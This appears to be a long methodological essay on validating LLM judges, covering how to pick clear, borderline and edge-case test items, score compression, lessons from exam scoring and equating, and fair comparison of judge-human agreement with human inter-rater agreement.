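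Such scores can mislead developers who use them to choose among good models. *RewardBench*, an earlier benchmark, consists of pairs in which one answer is better for a subtle but verifiable reason, such as a bug or a false statement in the other. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top reward models, those with higher scores on *RewardBench* tended to produce worse chatbots. Requiring a minimum score can rule out a bad judge, but a team needs other items to choose between two judges that both meet the requirement.

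The reply also works better for ordinary clear items than for misleading ones. A judge that passes "Yes, it will last the winter" is unfit for the job, but one that sometimes passes a polished answer to the wrong question may be good enough if such answers are rare in its workload. Such answers may become more common if developers use the judge's verdicts to improve a chatbot. Zeng and colleagues warn that judges swayed by surface qualities could favor models that merely sound like good assistants.

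## The case for choosing items by kind

Suppose three judges have met the minimum requirement on clear items, and the team has one afternoon of an expert's time left to choose between them. Another forty answers like "Yes, it will last the winter" won't help, because all three judges will give them a 1. Two proposals address this problem by choosing items for the faults they can reveal. Nakamura and colleagues would spend most of the human effort on boundary items. Chrome for Developers would mix obvious and subtle cases, on the assumption that judges also have faults that don't appear near the cut.

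The line-and-cut model supports concentrating test items near the boundary. If a judge passes an answer with probability p, the information its verdict gives about the position of its cut is proportional to p(1 − p). For a judge with a sharpness of 2, p(1 − p) is 0.25 at the cut, 0.045 at a distance of 1.5 and 0.0025 at a distance of 3. One verdict at the cut therefore gives about as much information as 100 verdicts on answers 3 units away.

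A validation set can lack borderline items by accident. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026), a person labelled 200 chatbot responses to check an automated judge and was highly confident about 199 of them. The paper acknowledges that these confidence ratings do little to distinguish the ambiguous cases.

*Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026), a study of compressed language models for finance, used disagreements between judges to find doubtful cases. Two candidate judges, DeepSeek and Claude Sonnet 5, marked the same 3,000 responses and agreed on 91.6%. One of the researchers then labelled all 252 responses on which the judges disagreed. A random sample of the same size would have contained only about 21 disagreements. The researcher sided with DeepSeek three times out of five. DeepSeek tended to reject answers that the researcher accepted, while Claude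 tended to accept answers that the researcher rejected. The team chose DeepSeek, partly because it was less likely to credit borderline answers.

The same study also gives a reason to include responses on which the judges agree. The researcher labelled another 252 of these. When agreements and disagreements were weighted by how common they were, DeepSeek matched the human on 91.4% of verdicts and Claude on 90.0%. These figures imply that both judges were wrong on between 5% and 6% of the responses they agreed about. Agreements were eleven times as common as disagreements, so these shared errors account for roughly 60% of DeepSeek's errors. A test set made only of disagreements would have contained none of them, though some may be mistakes by the only labeller.

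### The faults that each kind exposes

Clear items expose a judge that has misread the rubric or is using a broken scale. A judge told to score candor might reward a confident tone instead and give an uncandid answer, such as "Yes, it will last the winter", a 4. Or it might treat 1 as the best score and give the same answer a 5. Five clear answers are enough to catch either fault.

Boundary items can hide the same faults. A judge that reverses a five-point scale turns a 2 into a 4 and leaves a 3 unchanged, so it passes every answer that people score 2 or 3. If people split evenly between pass and fail on each of those answers, any verdict matches half of theirs, so the reversed judge agrees with people as often as a sound judge does.

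Boundary items show when a judge's cutoff is in the wrong place. Suppose a judge gives a 3 only if the answer names a part of the boiler that might fail. It scores the clear items correctly, because the clear pass mentions the heat exchanger and the clear fail names no part. But it gives a 2 to nearly every answer like "It should get through another winter, though older boilers do sometimes break down." Comparing pass rates reveals this. If people pass such answers half the time and the judge passes one in ten, the judge's cutoff is too high, even if nobody can say which verdicts were wrong.

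Items at the ends of the scale expose compressed scores. A judge might give a 2 to answers that deserve a 1 and a 4 to answers that deserve a 5, but score everything else correctly. It would make no mistakes on answers between 2 and 3, and its pass rate would be right. But if a chatbot improved so that its typical answers went from a 4 to a 5, the judge's average score wouldn't change.

This kind of compression appears to be common. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tested language models on essays from ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, which people score from 0 to 1,000. On average, the judges scored the weakest fifth of the essays 62 points higher than people did, and the strongest fifth 216 points lower. Across all the essays, the most lenient judge averaged 30 points above the human scores and the harshest averaged 189 points below. A correlation with human scores would not reveal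 that difference in severity.

Part of the gap between weak and strong essays could arise even if the judge didn't compress its scores. Human scores are noisy, so the essays that people scored highest include some that they overrated, and a second human reader would mark those down too. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) measured this effect on essays by learners of English, which two people had scored on six traits. When one rater's score was a level higher, the other's was only 0.50 of a level higher on average. This figure ranged by trait from 0.44 to 0.54 for the raters and from 0.14 to 0.54 for the judges. Some judges' scores therefore rose much less than a second rater's, but at least one judge's rose as much on at least one trait. An evaluator who suspects compression needs to compare the judge with a second rater as well as with the label.

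Judges' scores sometimes bunch in the middle of the scale and sometimes lean toward one end. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) notes that several earlier studies found judges avoiding both extremes. In the essays by English learners, people put 25.4% of their ratings in the top two levels, while none of the five judges put more than 9.3% there on any trait. But those judges used the bottom level more than people did, for 2% to 24% of scores against 0.4%. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found the opposite on general chatbot answers, where judges using a 10-point scale often gave more than 8 points to the answers people had preferred and only slightly less to the rejected ones. A test set needs items from both ends, since nobody knows in advance which end a judge will neglect.

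Unforeseen edge cases expose gaps in the rubric. If a judge gives a 1 to "I'm not able to advise on heating equipment", it has made no mistake, because the rubric doesn't cover refusals. Once the team adds a line such as "do not score refusals", the item becomes an ordinary test of whether the judge follows it. Similarly, if the judge gives a 5 to an answer made only of caveats and people give it a 2, the team probably needs to add a rule that a caveat counts only when it helps the user.

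### How exam programs train essay scorers

Exam programs have chosen items by kind for decades, though for human scorers rather than LLM judges. For each written question in the US national assessment, NCES provides 200 sample responses, and training papers are selected from these under the oversight of a committee of teachers and subject specialists. According to NCES's *Training Packets* (2008), scorers start with the scoring guide, move on to anchor papers, which are typical, solid examples of each score, and then do the practice sets and the qualifying sets.

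The practice sets have 10 to 12 papers each, in random order, with the harder papers usually in the second set. Scorers mark them alone. The trainer then counts how many people gave each score, announces the correct one and uses the paper for discussion. New York State does much the same. Its *Grades 3–8 English Language Arts and Mathematics Tests Scoring Leader Handbook* arranges the example papers from the highest score to the lowest but shuffles the practice papers. It also tells trainers to be ready to explain to scorers why a score should be neither higher nor lower, for example why a 2 is neither a 1 nor a 3.

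For longer answers, scorers must then pass a test. According to NCES's *Qualifying Sets* (2008), this consists of two more sets of 10 to 12 papers, which cover the whole range of scores and include common types of response. In some subjects they also include different levels within a score, such as a high "2" and a low "2". A scoring guide from the State of Oregon explains why this matters: a strong 3 looks very different from a 3 that is barely better than a 2. To qualify, a scorer must give exactly the official score on a minimum share of the papers:

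| Points on the scale | Exact agreement required |
|---|---|
| 2 | 90% |
| 3 | 80% |
| 4, 5 or 6 | 70% |

Someone who falls short may score on probation, get more training or leave the team for that question. By this standard, a judge that matched the official score on 70% of a mixed set of boiler answers would be good enough to start work. The standard is fairly loose, though. Over 20 papers, a scorer who is right only 60% of the time has a one-in-four chance of reaching 70%. NCES therefore keeps checking after scorers qualify. *Calibration* (NCES, 2008) describes sets of 10 to 20 papers that the whole team scores after a long break. Trainers can also use these sets to address a problem that has come up with a particular question.

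The examples that introduce a score should be clear, while the test should mix clear, borderline and edge-case items. Scorers also learn from hard papers, but only after seeing a typical 2, and always with an explanation. For an LLM judge, this would mean putting a typical 1, 3 and 5 in the instructions, perhaps followed by a few borderline answers with reasons, and testing the judge on different answers of every kind.

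There is some indirect evidence on how examples affect LLM judges. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, took essay rubrics with 10 to 18 example essays and cut the examples to three, one each with a high, medium and low score. They measured agreement between the judge and people with Kendall's tau, which depends on how often both put pairs of essays in the same order. On one essay question, tau fell from 0.437 to 0.387 for GPT-4o and from 0.576 to 0.571 for Llama 3.1.

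They also added three such examples, along with more context, to single-trait rubrics that had no examples. For the quality of an essay's ideas, tau rose from 0.474 to 0.552 for GPT-4o and stayed at 0.552 for Llama. Because the context changed at the same time, the examples may not explain all of GPT-4o's improvement. Tau also doesn't measure compression, since a judge that squeezes every score toward the middle can still put essays in the right order. Huynh and colleagues didn't compare typical examples with borderline ones, so the case for clear teaching examples still rests mostly on experience with human scorers.

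### An audit on edge cases

*AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (Bao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 91 prompts, all of them edge cases. Each looks like an ordinary professional request but has a hidden complication. In 34 of them, two aims conflict, such as speed and a patient's privacy. In 38, people with a legitimate stake would want different things. The other 19 lack information that determines the right answer. One of these asks for an email telling customers when a dashboard will "go live", but the timeline gives separate dates for the end of testing, technical access and the public launch. A good response asks which date is meant or leaves a placeholder.

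Four chatbots answered every prompt, which gave 364 responses. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.5 took turns as judge and labelled each response as aware of the complication, partly aware or failed. The judge had notes on how a good response would handle each prompt. Only 13.7% of the responses were labelled aware.

Three researchers then labelled 50 of the responses without seeing the judge's labels. They had sampled these by type of complication, so they could report each type separately:

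| Type of case | Responses | Kappa between people | Judge matches majority | Kappa, judge and majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting aims | 18 | 0.93 | 88.9% | 0.79 |
| Disagreement between groups | 18 | 0.91 | 88.9% | 0.77 |
| Missing information | 14 | 1.00 | 71.4% | 0.55 |
| All | 50 | 0.95 | 84.0% | 0.71 |

The judges did worst where the right response was to ask a question or decline to answer. They tended to reward responses that added a caveat but still gave an answer. In the boiler example, a judge making this mistake would pass "Assuming it has been serviced, it will last the winter" when the chatbot should have asked about the service history. The judges' instructions explicitly warned against rewarding definite answers when a response needed to ask for clarification, so the rubric covered this mistake, but the judges failed to apply it.

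The missing-information group had only 14 responses, so the evidence for a real difference is weak. The judges missed eight labels in total, four of them in that group. If the eight misses had been spread at random among the 50 responses, the group would have had at least four of them about one time in seven. The 95% interval for its 10 matches out of 14 runs from 42% to 92%.

The three researchers agreed on all 14 responses in the group where the judges did worst. Anyone who picked hard items by looking for human disagreement would have left these responses out. Looking for disagreement between models could also have missed them, if all the models were lenient in the same way. The researchers were trained on the rubric, so untrained people might have disagreed more often. Still, these edge cases resemble LLMBar's misleading pairs, which judges found hard even though people found them clear.

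As with any mixed set, the overall 84.0% depends on the proportions of each kind of item, so the separate rows are more informative. *Beyond Social Pressure* similarly spread its 152 validation items across chatbots and outcomes so that both resistance and surrender would be well represented. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), people rated 300 chatbot responses taken in equal parts from those that judges had scored low, medium and high, and the paper warns that this kind of design inflates agreement figures.

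### Must the items span the whole scale?

Exam designers have debated a closely related question for about twenty years. Large exams have several versions, and designers adjust the scores so that they mean the same thing on every version. This is called equating. *Scaling, Equating, and Linking* (Moses, 2025) describes a common way to equate two versions taken by different groups. Both groups also answer a shared set of questions, called an anchor test (unrelated to the anchor papers above). If one group does better on the shared questions, it is more able, and the designers can work out how much of the difference in total scores comes from the group and how much from the version.

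Sinharay and Holland challenged the traditional advice that the shared questions should be a miniature of the full exam, with the same proportion of very easy and very hard ones. In *Choice of Anchor Test in Equating* (2006) and *Is It Necessary to Make Anchor Tests Mini-Versions of the Tests Being Equated?* (2007), they kept the content and average difficulty the same but drew the questions from nearer the middle of the range. These sets seemed to do as well as miniatures, with about the same bias and random error. This helps in practice, because good questions that are very easy or very hard are difficult to find.

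As with boundary items, the reason is that a question nearly everyone gets right does little to show how two groups differ. Sinharay, Haberman and colleagues (2012), in *A Note on the Choice of an Anchor Test in Equating*, found from theory that under several standard models, a miniature of the full exam isn't the set that correlates best with it. Trierweiler, Lewis and Smith (2016), in *Further Study of the Choice of Anchor Tests in Equating*, replied that clustering doesn't generally maximize that correlation either. Sinharay (2017), in *On the Choice of Anchor Tests in Equating*, answered that clustered sets performed as well as miniatures in most of their realistic cases.

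The two sides of this dispute differ little, and studies of where clustered sets fail offer a more useful distinction for judges. *The Effects of Different Types of Anchor Tests on Observed Score Equating* (Liu, Sinharay and colleagues, 2009) used real exam data and found that clustered sets were generally more accurate, but recommended them only if accuracy at the top and bottom of the scale is not a primary concern.

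Akın Arıkan and Gelbal (2018), in *The Effect of Mini and Midi Anchor Tests on Test Equating*, separated the two adjustments that equating has to make. One is a shift, which moves every score up or down by the same amount. The other is a stretch, which widens or narrows the gaps between scores. They simulated 50-question exams with 10 shared questions, whose difficulty was spread either as widely as the full exam's or half as widely. With 500 people in each group and nearly equal groups and exams, the typical errors were:

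| Quantity estimated | Full spread | Clustered in the middle |
|---|---|---|
| Shift | 0.058 | 0.055 |
| Stretch | 0.052 | 0.097 |
| Final converted score | 0.397 | 0.370 |

The clustered questions did as well or better on the shift in 15 of the 18 conditions, but worse on the stretch in 16. They still gave slightly better final scores in 17, presumably because most people in the simulation were near the middle, where an error in the stretch has little effect on the score.

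These two adjustments correspond to two faults in a judge. We can write the judge's score as A × (human score) + B. A judge that is one point too strict everywhere has a B of −1, and a judge with compressed scores has an A below 1. Boundary items are good for estimating a constant shift, but a team needs items whose human scores differ widely to estimate A well. If half the items are 2s and half are 3s, the variance of the human scores is 0.25. If the scores are spread evenly from 1 to 5, the variance is 2. The team would need about eight times as many items from the first mix as from the second to estimate A equally well.

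One newer result seems to point the other way. Laukaityte and Wiberg (2024), in *Impacts of Differences in Group Abilities and Anchor Test Features*, found in simulations that a wider spread of difficulty increased both bias and random error. But they made the two versions of the exam equivalent, so neither version's scale was stretched relative to the other. An evaluator can't assume the same when testing a judge, because the judge's scale may well be compressed.

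The comparison with exams has limits. Hundreds or thousands of people answer each shared exam question, which averages out a lot of noise, but a judge may score each item only once, so the number of items doesn't carry over. Equating also requires both versions to measure the same thing, so it offers no guidance on refusals and other answers that have no place on the line. Unlike with exams, clear items are easier to find and label than boundary items, which take several raters.

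The most important difference is that a question of medium difficulty has an undisputed right answer, which people miss because they lack the ability. Its nearest equivalent for a judge is a paper like NCES's low "2", which is close to the line but has a score that experts have settled. The equating studies are therefore good evidence for testing judges near the cut, but they don't support filling a reference set with answers that experts can't agree on. New York's handbook treats those separately. It calls a paper that could fairly get either of two neighboring scores a "fence-sitter" and tells supervisors not to question the score a scorer gives it.

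If a judge only passes or fails answers and has already handled a few clear items and edge cases correctly, an expert's time is better spent mainly on borderline items. If anyone will average the scores or compare a 4 with a 5, the test set also needs answers from both ends of the scale.

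## Do models find the same items hard as people do?

Teams usually find borderline answers for a test set by picking answers on which people disagree. Those answers are near the people's cut, but they are near the judge's cut only if people and the judge find the same items hard. Suppose people and the judge both have a sharpness of 2, and the judge's cut is 1.5 units higher. The judge fails 95% of the answers at the people's cut, so its verdicts there hardly vary. It is equally likely to pass or fail answers 1.5 units further up, which people pass 95% of the time and would regard as clear.

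### Fourteen political science tasks

The most direct evidence comes from 14 tasks that Nakamura and colleagues labelled themselves and also gave to 13 models. Each task asked a yes-or-no question, such as whether a UN speech treats climate change as a security threat. The three researchers used the same codebooks as the models and didn't discuss hard cases. Tasks that were hard for people were also hard for models. In the seven more reliable tasks, people's alpha with one another averaged 0.61, and the models' alpha with people ranged from 0.47 to 0.64, excluding the oldest model, Mistral 7B. In the other seven tasks, people's alpha averaged 0.28, and the same models' alpha with people ranged from 0.29 to 0.44.

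To compare individual texts, the researchers held out each person's label in turn and used the other two people's labels to classify the text as clear or ambiguous. In the more reliable tasks, models matched the held-out person on about 89% of clear texts and 66% of ambiguous ones. In the less reliable tasks, the figures were 81% and 65%.

The real gap is wider because a text on which three people split two to one still counts as clear in one round out of three, when the dissenter is set aside and the remaining two agree. Without those rounds, the models' agreement with people on unanimous texts is roughly 93% in the more reliable tasks and 90% in the others.

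The 66% is also weaker evidence against the models than it looks. On an ambiguous text, the held-out person has the deciding vote, so this figure is how often models sided with the majority of three. A fourth person might do no better. If 78% of readers would say yes to a text, a new reader would match the majority of three readers who split two to one 66% of the time (0.78² + 0.22²).

Models also disagreed with one another more on texts where people disagreed. The researchers measured the models' disagreement as 2p(1 − p), known as Gini impurity. In the more reliable tasks, it averaged 0.075 on texts where all three people agreed and 0.250 where they split. In the less reliable tasks, it rose from 0.085 to 0.239. On sentences that another team's four coders had labelled for nostalgia, it rose from 0.163 to 0.304.

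But an average of 0.250 is only about what an 11–2 split gives, so the models were close to unanimous on many texts that divided people. The models also often disagreed on texts where people agreed. In the more reliable tasks, all three people agreed on 565 texts and split on 135. Multiplying each count by its average shows that about 56% of the disagreement among models fell on the texts where people agreed.

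The three people were the paper's authors and had no joint training, so their splits might reflect inexperience. A small check comes from five specialists with doctorates, who labelled texts from two of the tasks. For each task, they labelled ten texts on which the models agreed most and ten on which they agreed least. The specialists agreed with one another 93% of the time on the texts with most model agreement and 60% on those with least, which is little better than chance. Nakamura and colleagues also gave 165 crowd workers 20 texts each, chosen in the same way. The Gini impurity of the workers' labels was 0.24 on texts where models agreed and 0.38 where they didn't, so the workers found even the texts that models agreed on fairly hard.

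A simple text filter probably won't find items that people disagree on. The researchers tested six features, including rare words, hedging and negation, and the only clear association was that people disagreed more about longer texts.

### Boundary items that come from a vague rubric

People disagreed about some texts because the codebook left a question open. One task asked whether a parliamentary speech used emotive language, and the researchers agreed on only 53% of labels, with an alpha of −0.02. In one disputed text, a minister praises a colleague's campaign for her local hospital and offers to meet her. The codebook didn't specify whether such routine courtesy counts as emotive. In the climate task, a speech from the Maldives warned that environmental damage threatened the country's survival. The codebook listed such threats as borderline without specifying how to label them.

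Nakamura and colleagues tried to fix one codebook for deciding whether advice to US leaders during Cold War crises was mainly about an adversary's politics or its military. They added sharper definitions, explicit rules on what to include and exclude, and guidance for mixed texts. When the researchers relabelled the same 100 texts, their agreement with each other rose from an alpha of about 0.27 to 0.64. Several recent models reached alphas of 0.54 to 0.64 with the researchers.

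The researchers had written the new rules and seen the texts before, which may have helped them. The crowd workers are a fairer test because they received the old or the new codebook at random. On the same 20 texts, their Gini impurity was 0.42 with the old codebook and 0.29 with the new one. Their agreement with the researchers was 60% with the old codebook and 66% with the new one, but a difference that small could be chance.

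The boiler answer "It should get through another winter, though older boilers do sometimes break down" is a boundary item of this kind. Readers disagree on its score because the rubric doesn't specify whether a warning that applies to any old boiler counts. If the team adds "a warning counts only if it concerns this boiler", the answer scores a 2 and no longer belongs among the disputed items. It is still worth keeping to test whether the judge follows the new line.

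A fix that works for people may not work for the judge. Two small models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B, agreed with people less under the longer codebook than under the original.

### When people split and models don't

A vague rubric for the Thai bar exam divided human examiners but not the strongest models. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, three examiners and 26 models scored 15 answers from 0 to 10, using the same official regulation and reference answers. In three answers, the candidate reached the right conclusion without citing the decisive section of the law. The regulation gives 0 to 1 for a correct conclusion with unusable reasoning and 7 to 8 for one with good reasoning, but it doesn't specify which range applies when a citation is missing.

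One examiner scored the three answers 1, 1 and 2, and the other two scored them between 6 and 8. Of the 26 models, 22 averaged 5 or more on these answers and three averaged between 4.5 and 4.9. Only GPT-5.4 Nano's average, 2.3, was close to the strict examiner's, but it gave one of the three answers a 5.5.

The researchers looked most closely at Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro. Across all 15 answers, alpha was 0.77 for these three models and 0.36 for the examiners. Their individual scores are more revealing:

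| Answer | Examiners | Three models |
|---|---|---|
| Missing citation, first | 1, 7, 8 | 5.5, 6, 5.5 |
| Missing citation, second | 1, 7, 7 | 7, 5.5, 7 |
| Missing citation, third | 2, 6, 6.5 | 5.5, 6, 5.5 |
| An answer to another question | 6, 6, 7 | 7, 4, 6 |

Of all 15 answers, the three models agreed most closely on the two in the first and third rows. They disagreed most on the answer in the last row, which the examiners hardly disagreed about. A team using disagreement between these models to find hard answers would have picked that answer first and left two of the three that the examiners disputed until the end.

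All three models named the missing section in their explanations for all three answers, but they mostly judged that the omission left the reasoning "acceptable". That category is worth 5 to 6, and none of the examiners used it for the first answer.

The study is small, and the contrast depends on one strict examiner and three answers. The full panel also agreed less than the three strong models did, with averages on the disputed answers ranging from 2.3 to 8.5. A large and varied panel might have flagged those answers.

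### Judges that flip on different items

Even when models as a group find certain items hard, individual judges may have trouble with different ones. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) tested four small models as safety judges. Each judge read a record of an AI agent's actions and decided whether the agent had broken a written policy. The researchers then reworded the policy without changing its meaning, for example by moving an exception to the front, and three annotators confirmed that the versions were equivalent. A record counted as a flip if the judge's verdict changed.

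Weng and colleagues compared flips between pairs of judges using the Jaccard index, the number of items both judges flipped on divided by the number at least one flipped on. The index was below 0.20 for every pair and below 0.05 for two, although the judges agreed on 63% to 88% of verdicts under the original policy.

Low overlap is partly expected because flips are rare. If two judges each flip on 30 of 200 records at random, they will share four or five, which gives an index of about 0.08. An index of 0.20 would mean they share ten. Some records may therefore be hard for both judges, but even at 0.20, two thirds of the records each judge flips on would not be ones the other flips on.

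Many of the flips were also noise. GPT-5.4-mini's verdicts differed 6.8% of the time when the researchers repeated the same prompt, and about 7.9% of the time when they reworded the policy. A second run might produce a rather different list even for this judge.

The researchers also checked whether flips were concentrated on records that people find ambiguous. One of their benchmarks has two human labels for each record, one under a strict standard and one under a lenient one. They called a record ambiguous if its labels differed, so the definition didn't depend on the judges. The table gives the flips caused by rewording, after subtracting those that occur when the same prompt is repeated. It also gives the flips caused by replacing a strict policy with a lenient one.

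| Judge | Rewording, clear | Rewording, ambiguous | Strict to lenient, clear | Strict to lenient, ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 2.7% | 3.8% | 58.7% | 70.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.3% | 4.0% | 31.3% | 34.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.7% | 3.3% | 68.0% | 78.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 21.5% | 25.9% | 30.0% | 50.0% |

Gemini's rewording figures are high because they count unreadable replies as flips. For all four judges, rewording affected clear records almost as often as ambiguous ones. The lenient policy changed more verdicts on ambiguous records, but it also changed 30% to 68% of verdicts on records that people had labelled the same way under both standards. The judges' policies weren't identical to the human labellers' standards, so not all of these flips are errors. But they suggest that many records that were clear to people were borderline for the judges.

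In one of these clear records, an agent republished a copyrighted public-health article. Both human labels were "safe". DeepSeek-V3.2 also called the record safe in all three runs using the original policy, but called it unsafe when "is prohibited from" replaced "must not" in the policy. A larger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, changed its verdict no more often under rewording than when the same prompt was repeated, so this weakness may be less common in stronger judges.

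Nakamura and colleagues found a closer match with human difficulty when they varied the prompts for seven open models. Their 64 versions included or left out parts such as the definition and the classification rules, and six of the seven models varied their labels more on texts that people had disagreed on. But unlike Weng and colleagues, who kept the meaning fixed, they changed the task whenever they left out a rule, and rules matter most for borderline texts.

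Repeating one prompt ten times at temperature 1, which lets a model's output vary, gave different results across models. GPT-OSS-20B changed its label at least once on 41% of the texts that people had disagreed on and 11% of the others. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 1.9% and 2.0%. Only three of the seven models showed a clear difference, so changes in one model's labels are an unreliable guide to what people find hard.

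### Why the lists differ

*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how judges weigh different qualities, helps explain why hard items overlap on average but differ from judge to judge. In the study, 21 models compared pairs of answers, both overall and on 87 qualities such as clarity and specificity. When two judges preferred different answers, they still agreed about 86% of the time on which answer had more of a given quality. Agreement was lower on some important qualities, such as factual accuracy (64%). Seven people who compared 21 pairs on which the models had disagreed showed a similar pattern, agreeing 58% of the time on which answer was better overall and 93% of the time on the qualities. The researchers picked those pairs by hand, so the 58% shows that models and people can find the same pairs hard, but not how often they do.

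The judges mostly noticed the same things and gave them different weights, much as the Thai examiners did with the missing citation. Suppose an answer's position is a weighted average of how much doubt it admits and how useful it is, each scored from −2 to 2, with the cut at 0. Two judges who agree on every score but use different weights would place some boiler answers like this:

| Answer | Doubt | Usefulness | Position with equal weights | Position with 80% on doubt |
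|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only caveats | 2 | −2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| "It will last, but have the heat exchanger checked" | −0.5 | 2 | 0.75 | 0 |
| The clear pass | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Answers that are good in some ways and bad in others tend to be hard to judge, which would produce the average pattern in the 14 tasks. The weight a judge gives each quality determines which of these answers fall exactly at its cutoff, so each judge has its own set of borderline answers. Models that weigh the qualities similarly can agree on an answer that divides people. A team therefore can't use an average over 1,400 texts and 13 models to identify which answers are near the cutoff for the one judge it plans to use.

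### Two lists of candidates

A team should list the items that several people disagree on in a random batch and, separately, the items that several models disagree on in a much larger batch. Nakamura and colleagues propose that people revise the codebook after labelling the first random sample, and again after reviewing the texts that the models disagree on, until clearer rules no longer settle the disagreements. A set of boundary items is worth building only after these revisions, because each new rule can change old labels.

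Items that split models and items that split people should be on separate lists, even if some belong on both. If models disagree on an item but people don't, as with the copyright record, the label is reliable and a mismatch is the judge's error. If people disagree, as they did on the Thai answers, a judge that doesn't match the label may still have a defensible reading. Choosing items because people disagree on them also biases the score. A single accuracy figure for both lists would combine errors with readings that may be defensible.

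Neither list covers mistakes that all the models share on items people find easy, so the team also needs random items. Nakamura and colleagues allow for a similar gap when they estimate how common a label is. They count every ambiguous text first as a no, then as a yes. If 50 texts in 100 are clearly yes and 20 are ambiguous, the share is between 50% and 70%. Disagreement among models gives a first guess at which texts are ambiguous, and people check a random subset. If people check one text in ten, each ambiguous text they find among those the models agreed on counts as ten.

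Nakamura and colleagues advise dropping from the panel any model that agrees with people much less than people agree with one another, since its disagreement may only mean that the model is weak. This is sensible, but on the Thai exam it would probably have removed GPT-5.4 Nano, the only model that came near the strict examiner's reading. Its scores across the 15 answers had a correlation of just 0.22 with that examiner's scores and about zero with another examiner's.

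The judge under test should not help choose its own items. If a team tests it only on the answers it is least sure about, its confident mistakes never enter the set. The judges in the edge-case audit that rewarded a caveat when the chatbot should have asked a question might well have been confident in those verdicts. If two candidate judges were each tested on the items they found hard, the sets would also be largely different and the scores couldn't be compared. A team choosing between DeepSeek and Claude can use a panel of other models to find the items, then give both judges the same set.

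## What a score on disputed items can show

On the political science texts that divided people, the models' answers matched the majority's only about 66% of the time, but another person might have done no better. A team can't interpret a score on disputed items without knowing how well a person would do on them.

Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Correlation*, compared LLM judges with people separately at each level of human agreement. One of their datasets, MNLI, has about 10,000 pairs of sentences. Five people labelled each pair according to whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Claude 3 Sonnet labelled every pair 20 times, and the researchers used its most common answer for each.

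Overall, the judge's alpha with the human majority was 0.72, slightly above people's alpha with one another, 0.70. Splitting the pairs by how people voted gives a different picture:

| Human vote | Share of pairs | Alpha, people with one another | Alpha, judge with majority | Judge matches majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 | 89% |
| Four to one | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 | 78% |
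| Closer | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 | 61% |

The judge seems to beat people only on the pairs that people disputed. It got about one in nine unanimous pairs wrong. On SNLI, a similar dataset, it got one in five unanimous pairs wrong, although its overall alpha was only 0.05 below people's. These error rates come from a 2024 model with prompts not tuned for it, so newer judges may do better.

Elangovan and colleagues point out that even random labels can seem to beat people in this way. Suppose two readers mark boiler answers pass or fail, and a third labeller flips a coin. When the readers disagree, the coin flip must match one of them. Over 100 such answers, it matches each reader about 50 times, while the readers never match each other. When the readers agree, the coin flip still matches them only half the time. So if more than half the answers in a set are disputed, the coin flips agree with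 each reader more often than the readers agree with each other. With three options, a random label can match neither reader on a disputed answer, but the readers don't match each other there either.

### Three ways to compare a judge with people

*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) tests how much of a judge's apparent lead remains in a fairer comparison. It uses three software-engineering benchmarks that include every person's ratings, and starts with the judge that each original study found best.

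| Benchmark | Items | Raters per item | Scale | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code summaries, rated for content adequacy, conciseness and fluency | 1,163 | 3 | 1–5 | GPT-4-turbo |
| Commit messages, rated for how well they explain what changed and why | 400 | 6 | 0–4 | GPT-4 |
| Code, rated for readability | 124 | 9 | 1–5 | Mistral Large |

The researchers sorted the items for each criterion into high, partial and low consensus. A code summary had high consensus if all three scores matched, partial if two matched and low if all three differed. For commit messages, which are programmers' notes describing code changes, high meant six identical scores, partial meant a spread of one point and low meant a wider spread. Nine people rated the code for readability. Because nine people almost never agree completely, consensus was high if at least five gave the median score and low if fewer than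 three did. The low group held only 3% to 12% of code summaries, depending on the criterion and programming language, but about half of the commit messages.

He and colleagues then calculated three gaps between people and the judge, using Krippendorff's alpha:

Raw gap = α(people with one another) − α(judge with the pooled label)

Matched gap = α(each person with the median of the others) − α(judge with the pooled label)

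Pairwise gap = average α(two people) − average α(judge and one person)

A positive gap favors people and a negative one favors the judge.

The raw gap is unfair to people because it compares each person with other individuals, whose ratings are noisy, but compares the judge with a median, which smooths out some of that noise. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, measured this advantage on answers in eight Indian languages. When three people rated how well each answer did its task, their scores correlated with one another at 0.474 on average. Five LLM judges correlated at 0.418 on average with individual people but at 0.519 with the mean of the three, which made the judges seem to agree with people more than people agreed with one another.

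A standard formula predicts that increase. If people's ratings correlate at r with one another and a judge's correlate at j with one person's, the judge's correlation with the mean of k people is:

j × √(k / (1 + (k − 1)r))

With j = 0.418, k = 3 and r = 0.474, this gives 0.519. The whole increase comes from averaging out noise in the human ratings. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore set one person aside and compared both that person and the judges with the mean of the other two, and people again did better than the judges.

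The matched gap uses the same idea. It works less well with three raters, because the median of two ratings is almost as noisy as a single rating. The pairwise gap, however, doesn't pool ratings.

Over all items, people led in all nine of He and colleagues' comparisons on both the matched and pairwise gaps. The pairwise gaps ran from 0.04 to 0.31, and only the one for readability had an interval that included zero. The raw gap had put the judge ahead in two of the nine. The results on disputed items were more mixed:

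| Low-consensus items | Number | Alpha, judge with pooled label | Raw gap | Matched gap | Pairwise gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content adequacy, Java | 23 | 0.45 | −0.42 | −0.43 | −0.27 |
| Content adequacy, Python | 68 | 0.41 | −0.43 | −0.43 | −0.28 |
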